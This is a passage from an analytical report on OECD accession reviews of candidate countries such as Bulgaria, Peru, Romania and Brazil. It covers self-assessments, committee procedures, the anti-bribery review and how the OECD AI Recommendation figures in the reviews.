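Earlier preparation probably explains much of the difference between Brazil and Argentina. Brazil had examined 245 instruments by November 2018, more than three years before the Council opened talks (Casa Civil, *Pedido de acessão do Brasil à OCDE*, 2018). When it submitted its memorandum, Brazil had adhered to 108 of the 230 instruments on its list and had asked to adhere to 45 more. Argentina had adhered to 57 OECD instruments when it submitted its memorandum.

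Argentina's policy had also changed with its government. Argentina declined the OECD's 2022 invitation under President Alberto Fernández, according to MercoPress' *Argentina and Paraguay expedite OECD membership applications* (2025), but accepted it under Javier Milei. Milei's government then told the OECD that it could present the memorandum by the end of 2024, as Cormann said in the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina's OECD ascension bid is 'marathon, not sprint,' says top official*. The government missed that date by more than ten months.

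Some of the dates may also reflect the diplomatic calendar. Indonesia submitted its memorandum at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting, and Argentina submitted its own during a visit by Cormann, so either document could have been ready somewhat earlier.

A quick submission does not mean a quick accession. Latvia and Brazil took about the same time to submit, but only Latvia has joined.

### Organising the work across ministries

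The self-assessment covers subjects as varied as merger control, pesticides and school policy, so no single ministry can complete it alone. Brazil ran its self-assessment from the Casa Civil, which organised 120 workshops on 17 themes. In total, 972 federal officials from 26 ministries and 48 attached institutions took part, and 55 people acted as contact points for their sectors.

Peru named a lead body for each instrument and made it responsible for consulting the others. The finance ministry led the most instruments. Deputy trade minister Mera Gómez told Congress in *Proceso de adhesión del Perú a la OCDE* that her ministry had seven entries to coordinate, five on trade and two on tourism. A commission of the prime minister's office, the foreign ministry and the finance ministry oversaw the lead bodies.

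In March 2023, Peru gave this commission a new legal basis and created the post of High Representative to coordinate between the OECD and the ministries. The first High Representative, Valdivieso Santa María (2023), reported in *Proceso de adhesión del Perú a la OCDE* that the memorandum had taken about 11 months and covered 240 instruments. The government appointed her on 5 May 2023, according to the GOPA Consortium, a month before it submitted the memorandum. She arrived too late to shape much of the drafting, so the post matters more for the reforms that follow. She reports to the commission every quarter, and a special committee of Congress, established in 2016, oversees the government's work on accession.

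Bulgaria and Argentina put their foreign ministries in charge. Foreign ministries know the OECD and its members, but they usually have little authority over a health or finance ministry that sends a late or evasive answer. An office close to the president or prime minister has more, so the Brazilian arrangement looks stronger for drafting, though it also ties the work more closely to one government.

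### How self-assessments go wrong

A ministry that assesses its own work can easily treat a law as proof of what happens in practice, and so miss the weak enforcement that OECD Watch criticised in Brazil.

Headline percentages can mislead. In its 2018 exercise, Brazil's Casa Civil classed 84.5% of the 245 OECD instruments as "without conflicts", although Brazil had by then adhered to only 65 of them. Absence of conflict is a low standard. If a Recommendation asks governments to inspect chemical plants, a country with no inspection law and no inspections would still be classed as having no conflict.

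Bulgaria's prime minister, Galab Donev, said the country's memorandum had shown that it largely met OECD standards and that it could join in about three years with maximum effort (Bulgarian government, *Prime Minister Galab Donev*). By May 2025, the committees had completed 13 of their 25 reviews, and the government was proposing amendments to laws including those on whistleblowing, private security, securities and insurance, according to BTA's *Deputy Foreign Minister* (2025). Donev may still have been right about the standards, since "largely" leaves room for such amendments. But his statement gave little idea of how much legislation remained, and the three years have now passed without an invitation to join.

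Weak coordination causes different errors. One entry assigned to Peru's trade ministry concerned illicit trade through free trade zones. A good answer needs evidence from customs officers, who work for another body. If nobody asks them, the entry may describe the rules for the zones correctly but omit how often anyone inspects the goods. Argentina has sought outside help with this kind of work. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Support for Argentina's Accession Process to the OECD* describes a bank project, still in preparation, that would support the memorandum and strengthen coordination between institutions.

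Reviewers find these gaps by asking for evidence that the government did not include. The committees reviewing Peru followed the memorandum with questionnaires about legislation, data and practice, and planned visits to the country. They could also draw on the OECD's economic survey of Peru, for which OECD staff had interviewed officials, businesses, unions and academics in January 2023, before the government submitted its self-assessment.

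People outside government could find errors too, if they could read the document. Brazil's foreign ministry refused a citizen's request for information from its memorandum, saying the memorandum was a preparatory document. The citizen appealed at every level up to the federal commission that hears such cases. According to the Comissão Mista de Reavaliação de Informações' *Decisão CMRI nº 125/2025/CMRI/CC/PR* (2025), the ministry told the OECD in February 2025, while that appeal was pending, that it intended to publish the memorandum, and it then put the document online. By then the self-assessment was more than two years old, and critics could no longer send the committees corrections at the start of the reviews.

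### Instruments adopted after submission

When the OECD adopts or revises an instrument after submission, Indonesia must assess itself against the new text as soon as possible, and the relevant committee then evaluates that assessment. If the committee has already given its formal opinion, the Secretariat may evaluate Indonesia's position instead. The Secretary-General then reports on that position to the Council at the end of the process.

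Peru's list of instruments also keeps changing. Contreras Miranda noted in October 2023 that the figure of 230 dated from the roadmap and would change as the OECD approved new instruments. Peru also has to respond to revisions of existing instruments, such as the OECD's 2024 changes to its AI Recommendation.

The rule prevents a candidate from joining on the basis of outdated standards, but the newest standards may get the least scrutiny. If Romania's roadmap followed the same rule and the OECD adopted a Recommendation in a field where Romania already has its formal opinion, Secretariat officials could assess the country's position without a full committee review.

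## How a committee reviews a candidate

A committee rarely finishes its review of a candidate in one meeting. By mid-April 2025, Bulgarian officials had attended 61 hearings in OECD committees and working groups, 38 of them in 2024, and expected ten more by the end of 2025. The Bulgarian national news agency, BTA, reported these figures in *Eleven of 15 OECD Committees Complete Accession Reviews for Bulgaria* (2025).

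### The review cycle

An accession review begins like any other OECD peer review, with a questionnaire, a visit to the country, a background report by the Secretariat and a committee meeting at which delegates question the candidate's representatives. It then continues in five steps:

1. The members discuss the case in closed session, without the candidate.
2. The committee's chair writes to the candidate with the problems identified, the committee's recommendations and the next steps.
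3. The government changes its laws or practices and sends evidence that it has done so.
4. The Secretariat updates its analysis and the committee holds a further round of discussion, sometimes more than one.
5. Once the committee is satisfied, it adopts a formal opinion.

The Secretariat's visits are short. The mission for Peru's regulatory policy review lasted five days, although staff also held video or telephone meetings. For Bulgaria's health review, Kendir and Jerez Pombo (2026), two health experts on the OECD staff, combined published documents and data with interviews from a March 2025 mission, which met health officials, medical professionals and civil society groups.

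A committee with several candidates to review can easily run out of meeting time. In Indonesia's roadmap, the OECD suggests remedies such as extra online meetings, a limit on the number of accession reviews per meeting, and a lead delegate who studies the case on behalf of the others. A lead delegate ensures that at least one government has read the whole file, but the other governments may then rely on that delegate's judgement.

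A candidate may attend most committee meetings and see the documents, but it takes no part in decisions and must leave the confidential sessions, where members can discuss whether they believe its assurances.

The correspondence that follows can take a long time. The Investment Committee made recommendations to Bulgaria on 3 June 2024. In March 2026 Bulgaria's caretaker government approved a letter to the committee's chair about the country's progress, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Wins Official Positive Assessment of OECD Membership Readiness on Anti-Corruption*. The committee planned to review Bulgaria again in April, using an updated report from the Secretariat.

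The Secretariat can also help a candidate make the changes a committee wants, and experts from member countries can volunteer advice. This help is useful to a ministry that has never drafted a law on the subject. But it means Secretariat staff may help design a reform and later report to the committee on whether it is good enough.

### Changes before the opinion and changes after it

The roadmap does not define the "essential" reforms that a country must make before a committee gives its opinion, so each committee decides which reforms are essential. A committee can leave its other recommendations for later and ask the Council to set a date by which the country must report back as a member.

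Bulgaria's position in early 2026 shows what committees can insist on. In a lecture in Sofia on 6 February, Cormann described what the OECD still needed from the country, as BTA's *Joint Efforts of Political Parties Represented in Parliament over Next Two Months* (2026) recounts. Apart from bribery, he named four areas:

- In corporate governance, Bulgaria had to appoint the senior managers of state-owned enterprises transparently, and all the major enterprises had to apply international financial reporting standards.
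- In waste management, parliament had to amend the law to meet OECD requirements on the reuse and recycling of drinks packaging. The evaluation would begin only after it had done so.
- In investment, Bulgaria had carried out several reforms but had to take further steps before the committee could reach a conclusion.
- In public governance, the country needed amendments to its law on the judiciary, stronger oversight of campaign finance and a law on lobbying.

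These demands are much more specific than the Core Principles. By May, Bulgaria still had to amend its system for screening foreign investments to treat investors from OECD countries outside the European Union equally, according to Economic.bg's *Bulgaria is nearing the end of the technical phase of its accession* (2026). Members such as Japan and the United States would benefit directly from that change, so the examiners also had a commercial interest in it.

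Most of the four areas required legislation, and Bulgaria was about to hold a snap election when Cormann spoke. He appealed to all the parties in parliament to keep the reforms moving. The Secretariat had earlier suggested that parliament create a separate body to deal with accession, partly so that bills would pass faster.

### Bulgaria's competition law

The last stages of the cycle moved quickly in the Competition Committee's review of Bulgaria. A delegation from Bulgaria's competition authority, the Commission for Protection of Competition, attended the committee's session of 17 to 20 June 2025. The authority's deputy chair, Radomir Cholakov, reported on the committee's short-term recommendations. He promised prompt action on those that remained and on some medium-term recommendations, which Bulgaria had to carry out only after joining, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Briefs OECD Competition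 Committee on Its Progress in Implementing Recommendations*.

Parliament then took just over three weeks to amend the competition law. At the first reading on 1 October 2025, 109 members voted for the bill, 35 voted against it and 35 abstained, according to BTA's *MPs Pass First-Reading Revisions on Powers of Competition Protection Commission* (2025). Parliament adopted the final text on 23 October, and it took effect on 7 November, as CEE Legal Matters' *Amendments to the Bulgarian Competition Protection Act* records. The main changes gave the authority new powers and procedures:

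- It can reach a settlement with a company that admits taking part in a cartel, which should shorten the case.
- It can call in a merger that is too small for compulsory notification. The two companies must have a combined turnover of more than 25 million leva (about €13 million), and the authority has up to six months after the transaction to act.
- It can inspect companies' premises during a study of a whole sector, with a court's permission. Previously it could do so only in proceedings that might lead to a penalty.
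- It can bring in outside experts.
- It has more detailed powers to check what effect its earlier decisions had.

On 4 December 2025 the Competition Committee completed its review. BTA's *OECD Completes Bulgaria's Competition Review in Accession Process* (2025) reports that Cholakov told the meeting that the October amendments carried out every OECD recommendation that required legislation. The committee's chair, Benoît Cœuré, praised Bulgaria's efforts to strengthen the authority's capacity.

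The law had been in force for 27 days when the committee judged the authority's new powers. The authority could hardly have settled a cartel case or completed its review of a called-in merger in that time, so the committee had not seen how the powers worked in practice. It had other evidence about the authority, including its past cases. But some of the medium-term recommendations it left for later were meant to improve the authority's enforcement and transparency, so the committee left part of the question of enforcement open.

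It is also hard to tell which parts of the law the committee had asked for. According to BTA's *Competition Watchdog's Powers Modified by Amended Law*, only some of the amendments carried out OECD recommendations. The same act raised the maximum penalty for unfair practices in food supply from a fixed cap of 300,000 leva for large retail chains to 10% of a trader's annual turnover. *Bulgaria enhances competition law enforcement* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Wolf Theiss, also concluded that the reform went beyond alignment with OECD standards. The chair's letter would show what the committee requested, but such letters are normally confidential. A government can therefore present its own preferences as conditions of membership, and its opponents cannot easily check whether they are.

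### Romania's ten tax reviews

The Committee on Fiscal Affairs divides its work among specialised groups of tax officials. Romania had to complete a technical evaluation in ten of these groups before the committee could adopt its opinion, according to Business Forum's *Romania passes key OECD tax evaluation milestone*.

In Indonesia's roadmap, the Core Principles on tax cover double taxation, profit shifting, exchange of information between tax authorities, value added tax, tax crime and the supply of statistics. They also cover transfer pricing, the prices that companies in the same multinational group charge one another. If a Romanian factory sells parts to its German parent company at an artificially low price, its profit appears in Germany instead of Romania. Tax authorities therefore use the price that two unrelated companies would have agreed on.

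Few people know all these subjects in detail. A group of transfer pricing specialists can ask whether Romania's officials have the data to challenge a company's prices, while a general committee might only check that the law contains the right principle. But having ten groups also meant that any one of them could hold up Romania's application.

The evaluations took several rounds of questions, additional documents and adjustments. Romania also issued Government Ordinance 11/2025, which changed its tax procedure code's rules on transfer pricing and "amicable procedures". In an amicable procedure, the tax authorities of two countries try to resolve a dispute over who may tax the same income. In the factory example, Romania might raise the factory's taxable profit while Germany still taxed the same money. The company would then pay tax on it twice unless the two authorities agreed on a correction.

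Romania's finance ministry also changed its internal procedures. This matters because a right to an amicable procedure is of little use unless someone in the tax authority is responsible for answering the other country's letters.

The committee adopted its formal opinion in early 2026. According to Ernst's *OECD's Fiscal Affairs Committee issues formal opinion, key for Romania's candidacy*, it confirmed that Romania is committed to implementing the OECD's tax instruments and has the institutional capacity to do so, and that its policies and practices align with the best OECD standards. These two findings correspond to the roadmap's two tests. The finance ministry's public account gives the results but not the problems that the ten groups found. The ordinance is the clearest sign that the reviews led to a change in the law.

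### Peru's regulatory policy, discussed twice

Much more is public about Peru's review by the Regulatory Policy Committee, which examines how governments make and enforce rules. An OECD team visited Peru from 13 to 17 November 2023. The committee discussed Peru on 12 April 2024 and again on 10 April 2025, according to the preface to the background report (OECD, 2026).

The review concentrated on regulatory impact assessment, in which a ministry describes a problem, compares several solutions (including doing nothing) and estimates the effects of each before making a rule. By 2023, Peru had made these assessments compulsory for all national ministries and agencies under the executive. Its legal framework looked sound, but the team found that many ministries avoided the assessments.

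The law contained 17 specific exceptions, and a ministry could decide for itself whether one applied. It could also request an exemption by arguing that its rule did not create or change compliance costs. The OECD's *Evidence-informed regulations* reports that ministries commonly wrote several versions of a rule until one qualified for an exception. In the six months after the requirement took effect, the government commission that checks the assessments examined fewer than ten complete ones. Several people also told the OECD team that some of the commission's members had come under pressure over their decisions.

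The OECD's *Assessment and recommendations* contains 17 recommendations. For the second discussion, the OECD reported on Peru's progress with five priorities. The table summarises these priorities and Peru's response by early 2025.

| Priority | Peru's response |
|---|---|
| Complete the legal framework for regulatory policy | Published a detailed bylaw on 25 February 2025 |
| Find out why ministries avoid impact assessments, and match the depth of each assessment to the rule's likely effects | Carried out a study, trained officials, put the idea of proportionality in the bylaw and began work on thresholds |
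| Introduce reviews of existing rules | Set out the basis in the bylaw and began an implementation plan |
| Limit exceptions from public consultation | Required two consultations for every rule that needs an impact assessment |
| Help regional and local governments adopt the same methods | Began pilots with two regions and six local governments |

The bylaw was a substantial legal change, and the OECD's *Institutional framework and capacity for regulatory policy* credits Peru with good progress for adopting it. But the bylaw appeared only six weeks before the second discussion, and much of the other progress was studies, drafts, training and pilots. The OECD counted more than 2,300 officials who had received training or technical help, but gave no new figure for complete impact assessments. That figure would have shown more directly whether ministries had changed their behaviour.

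The five priorities left out the OECD's separate recommendation to narrow the exemptions from impact assessment. This weakened the reform of public consultation. The OECD's *Stakeholder engagement and transparency* explains that the bylaw exempts a rule from consultation only if the rule is exempt from impact assessment. A ministry that can still avoid the assessment can therefore avoid the consultation too. The priorities also left out recommendations on high staff turnover and the independence of utility regulators, although the OECD had identified both as problems.

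Peru's finance minister later dated the committee's favourable evaluation to April 2025, the month of the second discussion, according to Andina's *Peru promotes reforms in four key economic areas for OECD accession* (2026). The OECD's priorities called for Peru to demonstrate "progress towards" particular results, so the committee could conclude without waiting for the results themselves. A reasonable argument for this approach is that changing how dozens of institutions write rules takes years, and a committee that waited for complete success might never finish. The pilots also let Peru find out what local officials could do before it imposed new duties on them, as the OECD's *Multi-level governance for regulatory coherence* describes.

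Still, the review ended with the main problem unresolved. The summary of the OECD's *Regulatory Policy in Peru 2026* (2026) describes implementation as uneven and the use of exceptions as excessive, though parts of the text date from the first discussion. Peru presented its results to the committee again in April 2026, and Andina's *Peru presents progress on regulatory policy reform implementation to OECD* (2026) reports that they included reviews of more than 1,100 draft rules over three years. This suggests more activity than in 2023, but these reviews were not necessarily full impact assessments.

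### The Working Group on Bribery

The Working Group on Bribery conducts the strictest type of accession review. Most committees work mainly with non-binding standards, but this group monitors the Anti-Bribery Convention, which requires each party to criminalize bribing foreign officials and to enforce that law. Julia Fromholz, who heads the OECD's anti-corruption division, describes the convention in *The Fight Against Foreign Bribery* as the only binding international agreement on the "supply side" of bribery, meaning the people and companies that pay.

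The OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* explains that all 38 OECD members and eight other countries belong to the group, and that a country cannot join the OECD without joining the Anti-Bribery Convention. Indonesia's roadmap lists ten Core Principles for the group's review. They require full compliance with the Convention, liability for companies as well as individuals, protection for people who report bribery, and investigators, prosecutors and judges who can work without undue influence. The candidate must also be ready to examine other countries.

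The group's monitoring has numbered phases. In Phase 1, which focuses on the law, the country answers a questionnaire and two other governments lead the examination. They choose experts who help prepare a preliminary report, and all the parties then evaluate the country and adopt conclusions (OECD, 2024). Later phases cover how the country applies and enforces the law. Officials from other countries therefore help write the assessment, whereas most other committees rely on a report by the Secretariat.

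Romania went through the early phases as a candidate and began attending the group's meetings under its 2022 roadmap (Phase 1 report, OECD 2023). In the Phase 2 evaluation, the group told Romania to give its anti-corruption prosecutors enough resources and training for foreign bribery cases and to protect them from improper political interference (OECD 2024). By then, Romania had begun its first foreign bribery prosecution, which it did before joining the Convention. A prosecution is better evidence than a new statute because police and prosecutors have to use the law, although one case is little evidence of how they would treat a politically connected company.

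Bulgaria had a much longer record. It joined the Convention at the end of 1998, and the group reported on it in 1999, 2003, 2011 and 2021. According to the OECD's *Monitoring and evaluation*, the group urged Bulgaria in both 2011 and 2021 to do more to fight foreign bribery. In an October 2023 follow-up, when Bulgaria was already a candidate for OECD membership, it had to report on its response to the 2021 recommendations, and the OECD published the result (OECD, 2023).

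In March 2026 the bribery group accepted that Bulgaria had satisfactorily carried out all the key recommendations for accession. According to Bulgaria's National Audit Office (BNAO, 2026), the news came on 20 March, after a plenary session in Paris. The group praised Bulgaria's reforms on the criminalisation of bribery, the liability of companies, false accounting and the protection of whistleblowers. The justice ministry called the result an official positive opinion, but in May the foreign minister was still expecting the formal opinion. According to BTA's *Bulgaria Has Completed OECD Reviews in 18 of 25 Working Bodies* (2026), another committee was then completing an internal written procedure, in which members approve a text without meeting. That text was almost certainly the bribery group's opinion.

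The group left two recommendations for its regular monitoring:

- Bulgaria should allow special investigative techniques in separate proceedings against a company whose representatives have committed an offence.
- It should reconsider its ban on opening criminal proceedings on the basis of an anonymous allegation.

Even the strictest group allowed Bulgaria to postpone two changes that could affect how many bribery cases it brings. Both concern the ability to detect and prove bribery. An employee who knows about a bribe may be afraid to give a name, and a company's payments can be hard to trace without covert methods.

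The postponement is less risky here than in most other committees, because the group will continue to examine Bulgaria as a party to the Convention whether or not the country joins the OECD. But Bulgaria's history is a reason for caution. After more than twenty years of regular monitoring, the group was still asking for more detection and enforcement in 2021.

### The evidence and its limits

Committees rely on documents, statistics, interviews and officials' answers to questions. The roadmap gives them no power to enter a regulator's office, open its files or compel anyone to testify. If an answer is missing or unconvincing, a committee's main sanction is to postpone its opinion until it receives a better answer.

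Documents show what the law requires, but a committee also needs case files, budgets and staff numbers to judge enforcement. It usually gets these from the authority under review.

Statistics help only where the government collects them. For a set period after leaving office, Bulgarian officials may not work for organisations they used to oversee, but the government does not track moves between the public and private sectors, according to the OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026). Nobody can therefore calculate how often former officials break the rule.

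Interviews can uncover problems that a government would not report in writing. Peru was unlikely to say in its memorandum that ministries rewrote rules to escape assessment, and the OECD team learned of this by speaking to people who knew the system. Still, five days of meetings are a small sample, and people may hesitate to criticise a ministry they have to work with afterwards.

The evidence can become more one-sided in later rounds. For the second discussion of Peru, the OECD used information that the government supplied during 2024 and early 2025 to demonstrate its progress, and the only mission it mentions is from November 2023. Information from the government makes it easy to confirm that a bylaw exists, since anyone can read it in the official gazette. It is less reliable for finding out whether ministries have stopped avoiding the assessments, because the officials who report progress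 are also responsible for achieving it.

### Closed discussions and civil society

People outside government could fill some of these gaps, but the process does not include them in the committee's discussion. *Brazil's OECD Accession*, by the campaign network OECD Watch and its partners, calls on member governments to make the review transparent and inclusive. It presents case studies of how weak governance has affected people and criticises Brazil for excluding civil society from official decision-making bodies.

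If a government has removed its critics from an advisory council on forests, the council's minutes will contain fewer objections, and a reviewer who relies on official papers may conclude that the government's forest policy is uncontroversial. Case studies from outside groups can correct that impression, but the committee would still have to check them, because campaigners choose cases that support their demands.

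The OECD closes the meetings to preserve "a space for open and frank discussions" between its members and the candidate. That is a good reason to question officials in private, but a weaker one for withholding the Secretariat's analysis, and the OECD does publish some of its background reports. Bulgaria asked for the report on its health system to be published. The published versions omit the final evaluation but can still be critical. Peru's describes pressure on the commission and ministries that manipulated their drafts. Publishing embarrassing findings evidently doesn't have to end a candidacy, at least after the committee has finished reviewing them.

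The timing of publication is a greater problem. The Regulatory Policy Committee released its report on Peru on 27 January 2026, more than nine months after its second discussion. The Health Committee released its report on Bulgaria on 9 February 2026, three days after Cormann had listed healthcare among the completed reviews. Both reports came out too late for a Peruvian business association or a Bulgarian patients' group to correct them before the committees reached their views.

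Civil society groups have some influence through the missions, since the OECD interviewed them for both reports. But interviewees answer the team's questions and do not see what it writes. Under its existing rules, the OECD could publish the factual part of each background report a month or two before the meeting and invite comments, while still keeping its discussions closed. The main drawbacks would be some extra work for the Secretariat and some discomfort for the candidate.

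### Signs of a weak review

Outsiders seldom see the chair's letter or the final evaluation, but they can still look for signs that a committee has asked for too little.

- **The law has changed, but nobody can point to its use.** A credible review should include cases, inspections, penalties or at least a budget for the new work. The OECD's integrity indicators make this distinction: Bulgaria met 100% of the criteria for rules on conflicts of interest but 67% of those for practice. The OECD averages were lower, at 80% and 45%, so a committee that demanded full compliance in practice would ask more of the candidate than most members achieve.

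- **A demand that affects enforcement moves to the follow-up list.** Some recommendations belong there, such as a change in administrative culture that will take ten years. A short legal amendment that would let prosecutors act on anonymous tips is harder to justify as a later task, because parliament could pass it before the country joins. The committee should at least explain why it can wait.

- **Committees accept different kinds of proof.** The OECD would not begin its waste evaluation of Bulgaria until parliament had amended the law, while the Regulatory Policy Committee was satisfied with Peru's bylaw, plans and pilots. The subjects partly explain the difference, since a recycling rule is easier to put in a statute than a habit of careful analysis. A fairer test would compare how one committee treated the same problem in two candidates.

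## How artificial intelligence policy is reviewed

The Digital Policy Committee reviews most of a candidate's policy on artificial intelligence (AI), along with its policies on broadband, personal data and online security. The committee's main standard for AI is the AI Recommendation, which countries outside the OECD can also adopt. Four of the eight current candidates had adopted it before their accession talks opened, so they were already committed to it when their reviews began.

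### What the Digital Policy Committee examines

The OECD's *Participation Plan* for the committee lists five working parties, on AI governance, connectivity, data governance and privacy, digital security, and the measurement of the digital economy. The AI working party dates from 2022. A committee may rely on technical opinions from its working parties in an accession review, so AI specialists can examine a candidate's AI policy.

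In Indonesia's roadmap, the OECD gives the committee six Core Principles:

- policies, institutions and laws that support an inclusive digital transformation;
- affordable, secure and high-quality broadband;
- a safe online environment, especially for children, that leaves room for innovation and democratic expression;
- better access to data and more sharing of it;
- protection of personal data, and cooperation with other countries in enforcing privacy law;
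- management of security risks in information systems and critical activities.

The list mentions AI only in the first of these. A candidate should have policies to encourage access to digital technologies, investment in them, and their development, uptake and responsible use, "in particular trustworthy artificial intelligence systems".

The clause does not define "trustworthy" or call for an AI law, a regulator or any particular evidence of enforcement, so the committee decides what a candidate needs. Most of the clause is about spreading the technology, and only "responsible use" suggests limits on it. If Indonesia had a generous fund for AI companies and a code of ethics that those companies were free to ignore, the committee could reasonably accept the code as a first step or demand a binding law under this wording.

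An Associate of the committee is a non-member that takes part in its work on nearly the same terms as a member. To become one, a country must adhere to 13 OECD instruments on digital policy. One is the AI Recommendation, and the others cover subjects such as mobile roaming charges, children's safety and the security of critical services. A candidate for OECD membership must also take a position on all 13, so reviewers have to divide their time between AI and many other topics.

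### What the AI Recommendation asks for

The OECD Council adopted the AI Recommendation on 22 May 2019, after a group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society had prepared the ground. It was the first standard on AI that governments had agreed among themselves. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has two parts. The first sets out five principles for everyone who develops, deploys or operates AI:

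1. AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
2. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
3. They should be open about their systems, so that people know when they are dealing with AI and can challenge a result that harms them.
4. AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives, including under foreseeable misuse.
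5. AI actors should be accountable for how their systems work, keep records that allow others to trace decisions, and manage risks at every stage.

The second part contains five recommendations for governments: to invest in AI research, support the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, adapt their regulation, prepare workers for change, and cooperate with other countries.

Most of the Recommendation's wording is too general to serve as a test until someone turns it into specific questions. Under the third principle, for example, if a Peruvian bank used an AI system to refuse a loan, reviewers could ask whether the bank has to tell the applicant that AI was involved, which authority would hear a complaint, and how many such complaints it has upheld. The Recommendation does not require a particular answer to any of these questions. It calls for information that is "appropriate to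 the context", and for some details only "where feasible and useful".

The language addressed to governments is even softer. Governments "should consider" long-term public investment and should review and adapt their rules "as appropriate". A government could review its laws, decide that none needed to change, and plausibly report that it had followed the Recommendation.

An accession committee also compares a candidate with the best practice among members, but this may not supply the missing detail on AI because members' approaches differ. The European Union has a binding AI Act, the United Kingdom has principles that existing regulators apply in their own sectors, and the United States has a voluntary risk management framework. In its report on the Recommendation's first five years, the OECD (2024) cites all three as drawing on its AI work. If the committee accepts each of them as good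 practice, a candidate can follow the least demanding one.

The Council has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system to cover systems with implicit objectives, to make clear that generative AI is included, and to reflect that some systems keep changing after release.

The Council's revision of 3 May 2024 added provisions on false information amplified by AI, intentional and unintentional misuse, and environmental sustainability. The new passage closest to current concerns about losing control of advanced AI calls for mechanisms, as appropriate, to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

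The 2026 edition of the Recommendation lists no later revision. The committee's next report on it is due by May 2029, and after that the Council requires a report only every ten years. The Council can act sooner, as it did in 2023, but the required schedule is slow for a technology that changes from month to month.

### The countries that have adhered

In the AI Recommendation, the Council invites other governments to adhere. The procedure is probably much the same as for the Recommendation on internet policy, which requires little more than a letter. The AI Recommendation does not require a country's laws to be examined first.

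Six non-members signed up to the OECD's artificial intelligence principles with the then 36 members in May 2019. AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) lists Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Romania among them. Bulgaria and Croatia did not take part, as Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* noted at the time. By December 2023 there were 46 adherents: the 38 OECD members, those four candidates, Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine.

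Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counted it among ten non-member adherents, which would make 48 adherents in all, but the OECD's overview of the principles gives 47. Perhaps only one of the counts includes the European Union. On either figure, at most one other country had adhered since December 2023, so at least three of Bulgaria, Croatia, Indonesia and Thailand had not adhered by mid-2025.

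Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Romania made the commitment more than two and a half years before the Council opened accession talks with them, so the review adds an examination of whether they have kept it. For the other four, accession brings both the commitment and the examination.

That commitment may change little in Bulgaria and Croatia. Like Romania, both belong to the European Union, so the AI Act already binds them, and companies can face penalties for breaking it. A non-binding Recommendation adds few obligations beyond that. The review could make more difference in Indonesia or Thailand, which have no such law imposed from outside.

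Examining what countries do would add to the OECD's ordinary monitoring, which depends heavily on what governments choose to report. Twice a year the OECD asks national contact points to update a database of AI policies. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from the adherents and the European Union. Forty-one of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy, and three more were writing one. The OECD concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation.

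Those figures show that governments are active on AI, but a strategy can exist for years without affecting how a company tests its product. In the same report, the OECD described monitoring and evaluation of national AI strategies as "still rare". An accession review is better able to check whether a strategy has had any effect, because it includes visits and interviews.

Adherence is also a poor guide to a country's political system. Egypt and Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, have both adhered to a text that calls for respect for democratic values. Both would face much harder questions about those values if they applied to join the OECD itself.

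### The reviews on record

Romania received its formal opinion from the Digital Policy Committee on 19 November 2024, almost two and a half years after the Council adopted the country's accession roadmap. Romania's digital minister, Bogdan Ivan, led the delegation, and 90 representatives of 37 public institutions took part in person or online. Outsourcing Today's *Romania gets the formal green light of the OECD for digital policies* lists the main subjects as the governance of new technologies (with a focus on AI), open data and the use of public data in new products, cybersecurity, and digital skills.

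AI therefore received more attention than its single clause in Indonesia's roadmap would suggest. Outsiders know that the digital policy committee was satisfied with Romania, but not why, because the published account doesn't mention any AI law that Romania had to pass or weakness it had to correct. The effect of the tax policy review, by contrast, can be seen in a government ordinance.

The committee gave its opinion only six months after the Council added the provisions on misuse and on overriding harmful systems. By then, Romania could have explained how it intended to apply them, but it would have had few examples of doing so.

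The committee does not appear to have published its background report on Romania. The OECD has published a review of the country's digital government, but this was separate from the accession review. It covers how the Romanian state uses technology and data, and drew on the work of Romania's digitalisation authority, the government's general secretariat and 16 other public bodies.

In November 2021, two months before the Council opened talks, Bulgaria's government set up a working group on digitalisation and AI and put a deputy prime minister in charge of its work with the committee, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Government designates the Deputy Prime Minister for EU Funds Management* (2021). The innovation ministry later took over coordinating the review.

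An OECD team visited Bulgaria from 16 to 20 October, apparently in 2023. *In the period October 16-20 a technical mission of the OECD Committee*, from Bulgaria's Ministry of Innovation and Growth, lists about ten topics for the meetings, including electronic identification, broadband, mobile roaming, children's safety online and AI. If the team divided its week evenly among them, AI had about half a day, which is enough time to learn which ministry is responsible and what it plans, but hardly enough to find out how companies behave.

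The committee had probably finished reviewing Bulgaria by February 2026, since Cormann did not mention digital policy when he listed what the OECD still needed from the country.

For Croatia, the most useful public evidence comes from outside the accession process. In 2024 the OECD surveyed EU governments and interviewed officials about the European Union's plan for AI, and wrote a note on each country. Its note on Croatia, in *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, found that the country was still working on a dedicated AI strategy, although its broader digital strategies covered AI. Most adherents to the AI Recommendation already had a strategy by then, so a reviewer could have called this a gap.

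In February 2026, Prime Minister Andrej Plenković announced the adoption of a national AI plan for Croatia that runs until 2032 (Croatian government, 2026). Croatia was already writing the plan in 2024, and EU policy gave it another reason to finish, so the plan can't simply be credited to OECD accession.

Before it became a candidate, Brazil accepted an invitation in October 2018 to attend the committee regularly, and it adhered to the AI Recommendation the next year. It later created its own committee to oversee its national AI strategy. Peru also adhered in 2019 but was not on the committee's 2023 list of regular participants, and it attends as a candidate. Both countries submitted their Initial Memorandum before the two revisions of the Recommendation, so their original self-assessments cannot have covered the later provisions on generative AI and misuse.

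Thailand is in the opposite position to Peru, having been a regular participant since August 2018 without adhering by the end of 2023. Its review is much more recent, because Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul submitted the country's Initial Memorandum on 8 December 2025, according to the OECD. Thailand, Indonesia and Argentina all submitted theirs after May 2024, so they can be assessed against the current text from the start.

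### Joining the Global Partnership on AI

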